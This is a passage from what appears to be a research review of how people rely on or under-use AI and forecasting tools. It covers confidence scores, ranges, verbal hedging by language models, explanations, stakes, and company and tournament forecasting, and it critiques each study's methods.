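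In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated at 0.48 with actual accuracy. Ma and colleagues also looked at cases where only the person or only the tool was right. Choosing whichever had the higher estimated chance of being right was correct 76% of the time. Following the tool when its confidence exceeded 70%, and the person otherwise, was correct 67% of the time.

The main experiment had usable data from 289 participants and compared three ways of using the estimates with two simpler conditions. The tool alone was right 70% of the time.

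| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 72.1% |
| Advice with the tool's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with the tool's and the person's chances side by side | 75.8% |
| Advice at once if the tool was more likely to be right, otherwise only after the person had answered | 76.7% |
| Advice only if the tool was more likely to be right, with an explanation in every case | 75.4% |

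As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, showing only the tool's confidence didn't improve accuracy. It made people agree more with the tool whether the tool was right or wrong. All three designs based on the person's chances of being right did better, but only changing the order of answering had a statistically significant advantage over showing confidence alone (p = 0.027). The other two were fairly close to significance (p = 0.078 for each).

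A quarter of the people who saw both chances side by side said they ignored them, and some doubted that a system could judge their ability. Their doubts were reasonable, given a correlation of only 0.48. The method also requires each user to work through 20 cases first and needs many similar cases with known outcomes. A company that forecasts deliveries every day could collect such cases quickly, but one that forecasts sales of a few new products each year could not. Showing the average accuracy of similar users, as suggested earlier for mountain roads, would be simpler but wouldn't allow for individual differences.

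### Ranges for numerical forecasts

When a forecast is a number, a range can serve the same purpose as a confidence score. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is calibrated if it contains the outcome 80% of the time. A calibrated range can still be uninformative, like Tool A's scores. A baker's range could be the same every day and contain the actual demand on 80% of days over a year, but she couldn't use it to tell which days are hard to predict.

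Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, tested ranges with 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food and other orders through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A scheduling tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated what the driver would earn, using past earnings in the same city. Drivers were to use it on seven days within a two-week period, while continuing their normal work. Each saw one of four designs:

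- The basic design showed average earnings for each hour and for the week.
- The daily design replaced the weekly figure with one for each day.
- The range design added low and high estimates, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings.
- The hedged design used the same ranges but described them as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you will earn".

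Drivers who saw the range design trusted the tool more at first, although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible.

| Design | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Trust during use (1 to 5) | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Hedged range | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The figures for the period of use are statistical estimates that adjust for factors such as whether drivers thought they had earned as much as the tool predicted. The range design's advantage over the basic one was significant only before use. Trust and reliance again did not change together. Hedging seems to have removed the range design's advantage, but drivers with the hedged design still relied on the tool more than those with the basic one, as did drivers with daily estimates.

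The reliance measure was 0 for a day if the driver planned to use the tool less or pause it, or didn't complete the next day's survey. Someone too busy to answer a survey was therefore scored the same as someone who had rejected the forecasts. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days, and dropout was uneven between designs. With about 13 drivers per design, the differences could easily change in a larger study. The results also don't show whether drivers who relied on the tool earned more, so we can't tell whether the extra reliance was appropriate.

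At the same level of trust, drivers relied on the tool more after days when they thought they had earned at least what it predicted. In interviews, drivers liked the ranges but tended to focus on the high figure. Two thought the low figure was too low, and one of them lost trust largely for that reason. It seemed too low possibly because the percentiles came from many drivers' earnings, so it may have described an unsuccessful driver's normal day instead of a successful driver's bad one. A range based on each driver's own record could be narrower and more believable.

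Adding up the low ends of hourly ranges gives too low a figure for a bad week, because the bad hours rarely all occur together. Suppose a driver works 20 hours a week and earns $25 an hour on average, with a 10% chance of earning less than $15 in any one hour. The hourly lows add up to $300. If the hours are independent and earnings follow a normal distribution, the driver has a 10% chance of making less than about $455 in a week. If something such as bad weather affects the whole week, that figure will be lower, though probably still well above $300. A driver who sees $300 may reject a good schedule or decide that the tool's forecasts are useless for the job. Users who distrust a range may also narrow it themselves, as in the experiments by Goodwin and colleagues.

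### Confidence expressed in words

Language models normally answer in prose without a confidence score, so readers have to judge confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured internal confidence as the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer relative to the other options. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

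The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues looked for a *calibration gap*, the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own. They also looked for a *discrimination gap*, the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

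People overestimated how accurate the answers were when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the multiple-choice answers, so they probably took length and fluency as signs of quality. Readers of forecasts face a similar problem, because they can't check a forecast until the outcome is known.

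Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations of three lengths, each opening with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps became smaller. Opening the answers the model is less sure of with "I'm not sure, but" can therefore help people judge them without a number.

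The models are now old, and newer ones may word their answers differently. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which made uncertain answers more common than in ordinary use. Their remedy works only if the model's internal confidence is reliable. If a developer matched the wording to probabilities like GPT-4.1's forecasts of learners' success, readers would become more confident for no good reason.

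## How these signals can cause over-reliance in risky tasks

Accurate information about a tool or a case can lead someone to rely on the tool too much. A bakery manager who has seen good forecasts for bread may expect equally good ones for wedding cakes. A warning that a case is hard may make her doubt herself more than she doubts the tool. If someone explains why the tool made an error, she may ignore that error when judging the tool. If a mistake would be expensive, she may be glad to leave part of the decision to the tool. The evidence for these four effects is uneven, and most of it comes from tasks where people could lose no more than a few pounds.

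### Expecting success on one task to carry over to others

Nobody can try a general-purpose tool such as a language model on every task, so people try it on a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe these guesses with a *human generalization function*, which is how likely a person thinks a model is to get one question right after she has seen its answer to another.

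A more capable model can give people worse results if they guess wrongly about what it can do. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users who realise that the first model is good only at arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions and always get right answers. If users conclude that the second model can do all mathematics, they may ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, and a third of its answers will be wrong.

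Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of test problems. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People didn't change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict people's reactions to pairs that nobody had rated.

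Finally, they compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models, using this score for each pair:

Score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and b is the predicted belief that it would. The weight α makes wrong answers count more. It corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only if she thinks its chance of being right is at least α ÷ (1 + α), so α is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 99 for a threshold of 99%. Vafa and colleagues divided the result by its maximum, so a perfect score is 1.

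| User's threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when errors have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

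The differences at high thresholds are tiny, though. At 99%, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have had about questions the model got wrong. On those questions, they would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca about 61%. The score also doesn't account for how many wrong answers there were. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than Alpaca, so someone who trusted both equally would run into fewer errors with GPT-4. Nobody in the study gave a model a task or lost anything when it failed.

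The survey also provides little evidence that people generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. BERT predicted that people would change their beliefs 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, it predicted that people who saw a model correctly answer a basic question about colour would be unlikely to change their minds about how the model would do on a complex chemistry question, but would be more likely to if it got the colour question wrong.

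Vafa and colleagues list a different kind of failure, in which people reasonably assumed that a model which can do one thing can also do something similar or easier. People raised their expectations of Llama-2 after it worked out an economic quantity, but it then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. The models' abilities were too uneven for people's assumption to hold.

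All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is no guide to current systems, and people's expectations may also have changed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect similar gains on untested tasks, but it assumes such misperceptions instead of measuring them. It is fairly clear that a few answers can give people a wrong idea of what a model can do, but so far only plausible that success on easy tasks causes over-reliance on hard ones.

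### Doubting oneself more than the tool

In Gao and Lee's model, a user's preference for the tool is her trust in it minus her self-confidence. Suppose a "hard case" label lowers a dispatcher's trust from 0.8 to 0.7 and her self-confidence from 0.7 to 0.5. Her preference for the tool then doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, even though she trusts it less. Relying more on the tool would be a mistake for the experienced dispatcher on mountain roads, where she forecasts better than it does, but not on a route that is hard only for people.

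People seem to react to difficulty labels. In a visual-search experiment by Schwark and colleagues, participants were more likely to use an automated aid on tasks labelled as difficult, whether or not the tasks were difficult. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe that experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* and report two of their own, in which they varied actual difficulty and the aid's reliability together.

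In the first, 36 students in Taiwan judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with two seconds for each. Some shapes were easy to classify and others were borderline. In two of three sessions, an avatar above the shape suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82% of the time and the other 50%. Students received feedback after every trial and completed 1,200 trials each.

Students were more accurate when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong, by about 8 percentage points on hard shapes and 4 on easy ones. Wrong suggestions from the better aid also slowed correct answers, by 77 milliseconds on hard shapes and 50 on easy ones. In the second experiment, another 36 students saw the different aids in random order. Wrong suggestions again hurt performance more on hard shapes, and their effect on accuracy was not significant on easy ones.

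The aid therefore influenced students more when they found the task hard, but this doesn't mean they relied on it too much. In the second experiment, the better aid made students more accurate on hard shapes than they were without help, because its good suggestions helped more than its bad ones hurt. The aid that was right only half the time made no significant difference.

However, the first experiment may underestimate the harm. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave a wrong suggestion on a hard shape. The researchers took this as a sign that the students weren't engaged in the task, but extreme over-reliance would produce the same errors.

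Neither experiment measured trust or self-confidence, so we don't know whether students doubted themselves more than the aid. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that trust itself rises with difficulty, which would also increase reliance. However, Salimzadeh and colleagues found that people relied more on help in complex and uncertain tasks, with no change in trust. Difficulty doesn't always increase reliance. Some people overestimate their ability and think they don't need help with a hard task, and participants in Dietvorst and Bharti's studies used the algorithm less as outcomes became noisier.

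### A simulation of difficulty and over-reliance

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, studied the effect of difficulty in a computer simulation with no human participants. It has 400 simulated users, each of whom faces 100 tasks in a row. For each task, a user weighs up three options:

- Solving the task alone is worth her chance of success minus the effort, which grows with difficulty.
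- Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth her trust in the AI minus a small cost of using it.
- Checking the AI's answer is worth the score she expects after correcting errors, minus the cost of using the AI and the cost of checking, which also grows with difficulty.

The user usually picks the option worth the most, then updates her trust. She learns how good the answer was if she checked it, but otherwise gets a weaker and overly favourable impression.

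Biswas scores over-reliance as 1 when a user accepts a wrong answer unchecked, 0.5 when they accept a partly correct one unchecked, and 0 otherwise. Average over-reliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest with a poor AI. With a good AI, it was 0.16 on the hardest tasks. It also rose from about 0.3 to about 0.5 when users could see others accepting answers unchecked and became more inclined to do the same.

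These figures show what would happen under the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence of what people do. Over-reliance rises largely because Biswas assumes that on harder tasks, users working alone succeed less often and need more effort, checking is harder, and the AI makes more errors. The simulation also can't show that self-doubt causes over-reliance, because its users know their own chances of success exactly.

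The measure also counts bad luck as over-reliance. Suppose accepting the AI's answer is the best option, and the answer is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. A user who always accepts it will still have an over-reliance score of 0.15. Biswas therefore prefers to measure *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen option is on average than the best one.

| AI and tasks | Over-reliance | Regret |
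|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.280 | 0.167 |

On hard tasks, users accepted more bad answers from the poor AI but had more regret with the good one. Biswas explains that users deferred to the good AI too often, and that they lost less with the poor AI because they couldn't have done well alone. This explanation is incomplete, since the users' own ability was the same in both cases. Still, the table is a good reason not to treat the number of accepted errors as a measure of harm.

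### Explaining why a tool makes errors

Knowing why a tool fails should help people notice when it is about to fail again, but it can also make past errors seem excusable. Suppose a manager learns that her demand model did badly in April because it didn't allow for the changing date of Easter. She might distrust the model next Easter, or she might treat April as an exception and trust it as much as ever.

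Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found signs of the second reaction in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who knew why it might make errors trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve the extra trust.

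The explanation therefore seems to have corrected under-reliance on good aids but encouraged over-reliance on poor ones. We would expect this if people use an explanation to forgive errors in general instead of to predict particular ones. This result is direct evidence that explaining errors can cause over-reliance, although looking for a soldier in a picture is quite different from forecasting.

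In more recent experiments, researchers have mostly explained the tool's answers instead of its errors. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then see an AI system's answer and decide whether to change their own. The system was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right in only half the cases. No participant learned which answers were right, but about half also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the system's answer.

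On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they would have done better without the system. After the task, they rated how transparent and competent the system seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings were related to harmful switches (from right to wrong).

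| Link between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Standardised estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through seeing the system as responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the system equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it transparent were thus better at resisting wrong answers. But people who found it transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues suggest that people who see a system as responsible feel less need to check its answers.

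The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, so people who had often followed the system may have rated it more highly to justify their choices. The explanations had a correlation of just 0.105 with harmful switches, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. Perceived transparency also had nearly the same total association with helpful switches (0.174) as with harmful ones, so people who saw the system as more transparent may simply have followed it more often.

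Explanations may also have very little effect. Patton and colleagues had 128 people play a game in which they steered a ship and watched how six other ships responded. One of the six was either hunting or shadowing them, and they had to work out which ship it was and what it was doing. In earlier versions of the game without an aid, people got this right about half the time. In this study, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship, and half the participants also read why it had picked that ship. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanation had only a limited effect on every aspect of performance. Patton and colleagues had speculated beforehand that people may not pay attention to explanations when a task is already demanding.

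Neither experiment contradicts Dzindolet and colleagues, because neither gave people a reason to excuse the tool's errors. A designer who adds a note such as "unreliable in snow" should therefore check whether drivers trust the tool less in snow, not just whether they understand the note.

### Higher stakes and reliance on wrong advice

High stakes could make people check a tool's advice more carefully or make them want its support. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, expected more careful checking but found some evidence of the opposite. The study analysed results from 52 people recruited online, who diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of virtual creatures. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of several symptoms. Participants diagnosed the same 40 pictures twice, first alone and then with an AI system that diagnosed 28 of them correctly.

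In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a bonus of £1.50 if they were at least 75% accurate. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, and they expected £4.50 for 90% accuracy. Less accurate participants expected a smaller bonus or none. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

The raised-stakes group took longer over each decision when they had the AI's help. They were no more accurate, and their trust in the system was about the same, but they over-relied on it significantly more, with a small to medium effect. Johnson measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong diagnoses on which the participant's final answer was also wrong. This includes errors people would have made without the AI.

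The measures that exclude such errors point the same way but are less conclusive. The table gives the median for each group.

| Measure | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice (RSR) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.054 |

Johnson also found that, in the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer to decide had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the raised-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). This doesn't match Johnson's description of that group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

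The study is small, and the two groups differed in the difficulty of their targets as well as in the stakes. A target of 90% is much harder to reach than 75%, especially with an AI system that is right only 70% of the time. Participants may have turned to the AI because they doubted they could reach the target alone, rather than because they feared the consequences of an error.

Larger experiments suggest that putting money at stake makes people rely on AI less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, or say they didn't know. The researchers chose these questions because their language model almost always got them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants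 gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying they didn't know.

| Experiment and stakes | Right without AI | Right with AI | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, money | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no money | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, money | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
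| Study 4, no money | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, money | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

In Studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to ask for advice, and those with money at stake asked for it less often. In Study 3, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without money at stake. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. Money at stake made people with AI more accurate in all three studies, so it reduced the harm from bad advice.

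But much of the harm remained. In Study 3, participants with both AI and money at stake were wrong about three-quarters of the time, a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without AI. In Study 2, access to AI raised average confidence from 38 to 74 out of 100, even with money at stake.

People may have reacted reasonably despite these losses, since someone who expects an AI system to be right most of the time has good reason to follow it on a question she can't answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ when advice is usually right, and that larger stakes might reduce it further. They cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people relied less on automation when they were accountable for accuracy.

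Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, also found that participants were more likely to check automated advice, and to reject it if it was wrong, when a decision was high-risk. Participants reported a higher workload for these decisions.

The result from Loft and colleagues may differ from Johnson's because their participants could verify the advice, so extra effort could uncover errors. Johnson suggests that the pictures of creatures were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement. Looking at them for longer may not have helped. A forecast may be only partly checkable. A manager can check whether a demand model accounts for next week's street festival, but she can't look up next week's sales. If this explanation is right, high stakes will make her more careful about the errors she can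 find and perhaps more dependent on the tool for the rest. No experiment described here tested this directly, and the evidence that stakes alone cause over-reliance is weak.

### Varying the signal and the stakes together

To learn whether a signal causes more over-reliance when errors have serious consequences, researchers have to vary both the signal and the consequences in the same experiment. Most of the studies above varied only one. Vafa and colleagues varied the consequences of errors in a formula, not in people's actual decisions. The snowfall experiments varied the tool's reliability and the raw data but not the consequences of a wrong decision.

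The closest test for capability information is the ten-cent bonus in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, which made no significant difference. But ten cents is a small stake, and the bonus rewarded right answers without penalizing wrong ones.

Loft and colleagues varied both risk and the automation's *transparency*, which broadly means how much users can see of what it is doing and why. Greater transparency didn't make decisions more accurate, but people checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. An informative display may therefore reduce the extra caution people take when stakes are high. This apparently saved time and did no harm in the experiment, but it could be dangerous with a less reliable aid, because people would miss errors they would otherwise have checked for.

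The most relevant experiment on predictability information is by Schwark and colleagues. Labelling a task "difficult" generally led people to use the automated aid more. But when tasks with that label also carried higher rewards, people tended to rely more on their own abilities, so the higher stakes seemed to counteract the label's effect.

It isn't necessarily good news, because relying on oneself on a hard case helps the experienced dispatcher but hurts the new one.

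## Forecasting tools in companies and forecasting tournaments

Companies stake far more on forecasts than anyone could lose in these experiments, and they may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right. By then conditions may have changed, which makes the tool's past accuracy a weaker guide to its next forecast. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) explain that statistical models usually do well when there are plenty of relevant past data, but do badly on rare events and when circumstances have changed in ways the data don't yet reflect.

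Rare events can also cause most of the losses from forecast errors while hardly appearing in a tool's record. Suppose errors in a manufacturer's demand forecasts normally cost it $10,000 a month, but about once in ten years demand collapses and that month's error costs $3 million. Collapses then account for about 72% of its expected losses. If a collapse is equally likely in any month, a three-year record has a 74% chance of containing none, so a tool that would foresee a collapse could have the same record as one that wouldn't.

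Managers can also misjudge changing conditions. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes an experiment in which MBA and PhD students forecast artificial data that sometimes jumped to a new level. The students detected the jumps later than a simple statistical method did and saw patterns in random fluctuations. People have an advantage when they have information the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a model that predicts who will go to the cinema. However accurate the model is, anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg can better predict whether that person will go.

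### Cisco, Nike and Zillow

Gao and Lee give two examples of costly over-reliance on forecasting software. Decision-makers at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, relied too much on their forecasting tool, they write, and failed to foresee a slowdown. Sales fell by 30%, and the company wasted $2.2 billion of inventory. Nike ordered $90 million of shoes based on a system's forecast and ended up with a large surplus.

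Gao and Lee support these accounts with a few press articles from 2001 to 2003, and they don't report what Cisco's managers would have forecast without the software. If the managers' own forecasts would have been as high as the software's, they would have bought too much stock anyway, so the loss alone doesn't show that they relied too much on the software.

Duplicate orders are another possible explanation for this kind of loss. When equipment is scarce, customers may order the same item from several suppliers and plan to cancel all but one order. Suppose 1,000 customers each want one router, and half of them order it from two suppliers. The suppliers will receive 1,500 orders for 1,000 routers. A tool that analyses those orders perfectly will still overestimate demand by 50%, and so will a manager who reads the order book herself. If this happened at Cisco, trusting the tool less would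 have helped only if it had led someone to check the orders for duplicates.

It is unclear whether Nike's staff or its system failed. Feddersen cites the episode as a problem with automated demand forecasting, which puts more of the blame on the system. A faulty installation could make good software produce bad forecasts, but staff would still have over-relied on it if the forecasts looked odd enough that a sensible planner would have doubted them. If managers let the system place orders without giving planners a chance to check them, the failure is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation.

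Zillow, an American property website, closed its home-buying business in 2021. The business relied on forecasts of what homes would resell for, so it may have failed because the company trusted a model too much. Incentives could have produced the same losses. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a home will resell for $300,000, but staff who are rewarded for the number of homes they buy offer $315,000. The company loses $15,000 because its staff ignored the forecast. Prices may also have been too unpredictable for anyone to forecast well enough, in which case leaving the business was a sensible response to information about how predictable they were.

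Telling these explanations apart would require the original forecasts, any changes staff made to them, and a record of what staff knew at the time. Without these records, over-reliance is only a plausible cause of the losses at Cisco and Nike, and Zillow's closure is even weaker evidence of it. Well-known failures are also a biased sample, because a company that loses money when a manager overrides a good forecast is less likely to become a famous example of bad forecasting software.

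### Under-use of forecasts at work

Research suggests that forecasters are more likely to ignore software than to rely on it too much. *Reliance, trust and heuristics in judgmental forecasting* (2014), a review of studies on how people forecast with and without computers, found that people widely disregarded computer advice. They did so more when tasks were more complex and when they thought the system performed worse. The review describes explanations and information about past performance as promising ways to raise trust, but reports that researchers disagreed about how to present them.

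The finding on complexity is the opposite of Salimzadeh and colleagues' result with trip planning, perhaps because a forecaster can always extend a line on a graph and feel she has an answer. The review found that people base their forecasts largely on the latest outcomes and general features such as the average and the trend. Noise probably adds to the problem, as it did in Dietvorst and Bharti's studies.

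Under-use isn't always a mistake, because experienced managers often know things that the software doesn't. Feddersen reviews several studies of forecasting inside companies:

- In five companies, expert and statistical forecasts were about equally good, and combining them improved accuracy. The managers' forecasts explained about 25% of the variation that the models had missed.
- Experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method when demand was stable, and better when it was highly variable.
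- At a British healthcare company, managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts to revise. Their changes improved accuracy overall, but made forecasts too optimistic.
- At a British pharmaceutical company, large reductions helped. Increases made forecasts worse on average, especially small increases.

The last two results suggest that managers should change a forecast only when they have a strong reason. Someone who changes a forecast by 3% has probably not heard about a cancelled contract or a new competitor. She may dislike the number, or want to show that she has reviewed it. Feddersen also cites accounts of staff who deliberately bias forecasts to suit their department. Such changes aren't evidence of distrust, because the staff may believe the original forecast.

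Managers can also make a forecast worse by using correct information that the model has already taken into account. If a shopkeeper adds 50 loaves for a street festival that the model has already allowed for, her forecast will be 50 loaves too high. To avoid this, she needs to know what the model accounts for, which is one argument for showing her how it produced its forecast.

### Showing and adjusting the parts of a forecast

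Feddersen tested this idea with 230 people recruited online, most of whom worked in management or sales or wanted to. They reviewed two-week forecasts of daily sales for three food products, based on real Walmart data. The forecasts came from Prophet, a program that adds up a general sales level, a yearly pattern, a weekly pattern and the effects of special events. For example, it forecast sales of 70 for one product on Memorial Day by starting with a level of 72, subtracting 28.4 because sales are low in late May and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and adding 43.1 for the holiday.

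One group saw only the forecasts, while a second also saw the components. Both could change the forecast for any day. A third group saw the components and could change them as well as the forecasts, for instance by redrawing the weekly pattern.

| | Forecast only | Components visible | Components adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts people changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Size of changes | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
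| Average error relative to Prophet's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of relative error | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

The size of changes is the total amount people moved the forecasts, divided by the amount that would have made them perfect. A relative error above 1 means people made the forecasts worse, which all three groups did on average.

The paper's abstract describes the changes people made with adjustable components as the most detrimental overall. Their average error was the highest, but the differences between the groups were small and not statistically significant. It is clearer that their errors varied the most. Changing a component is riskier than changing one day's figure because it can affect many days. People in this group made four of the five largest changes in the experiment, and those who made them had changed only the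 components.

People who could adjust the components also reported understanding the model less than those who had seen no explanation. Feddersen suggests that the complicated display made them realise how much they didn't understand. If so, the people who saw only the forecast were overconfident, and their higher satisfaction isn't a reason to prefer showing only the forecast.

Participants had no information that Prophet lacked, so they had little chance of improving on it. They earned up to $1 per product for making a forecast more accurate and lost nothing for making it worse. Someone who cared only about the money should have changed every forecast, even if they trusted it. Feddersen chose this bonus to imitate companies that don't track whether changes help and describes the experiment as a worst case. The task with no explanations took less time for the same pay, so it may have attracted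 more experienced participants.

On average, people's changes improved forecasts only for products where Prophet had done worse than exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. One of Prophet's forecasts for these products was visibly too low on the graph. People could apparently recognise an obvious failure, but they also changed many good forecasts.

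### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

Benjamin and colleagues report a much longer test of forecasting. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and machines together could forecast better than people alone. In the round from April to November 2019, 1,085 users forecast 398 questions on subjects such as elections, oil prices and disease outbreaks.

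The competition measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible answer and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% on yes–no questions scores 0.5.

Benjamin and colleagues built a system called SAGE and randomly assigned its 547 users to three versions. One showed charts of past data, one added a statistical model's forecast, and one also let users change the model's settings. Charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the questions. The other 538 users, on a separate platform, saw neither. The table gives users' scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Lower scores are again better.

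| What users could see | Average | Median | Cut-off for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or model forecasts | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecasts | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. Skilled forecasters may be better at recognising when a model has missed something. But the table doesn't prove that the forecasts help skilled people, because it compares the best scores in each group rather than the scores of people whose skill was measured beforehand. Scores also varied more among users who saw model forecasts, and greater variation alone produces more very good and very bad scores.

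Letting users adjust the models didn't clearly help. They rarely used the options and did not do well on the questions where charts were available. A half-hour of training on combining models with their own judgement seems to have been more useful, since trained users later forecast more accurately than those who had read general articles about forecasting.

SAGE's best method of pooling forecasts scored 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best method on the other platform, an improvement of about 10%. SAGE's method also used the other platform's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of machine help. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that pooling everyone's forecasts with their weighting method would have produced about 97% of the advantage, and that adding model forecasts to the pool supplied the rest. The models may have contributed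 more than that indirectly, because some users saw the model forecasts before making their own. On questions with a strong model, pooled forecasts from people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The models were good enough that most users should have given them more attention. The best two beat the average human forecast and came close to the best pooled human forecast, although a few of their forecasts were very bad. People and models also tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between one model's scores and the pooled human scores. In principle, a user who knew which questions suited the model could forecast much more accurately.

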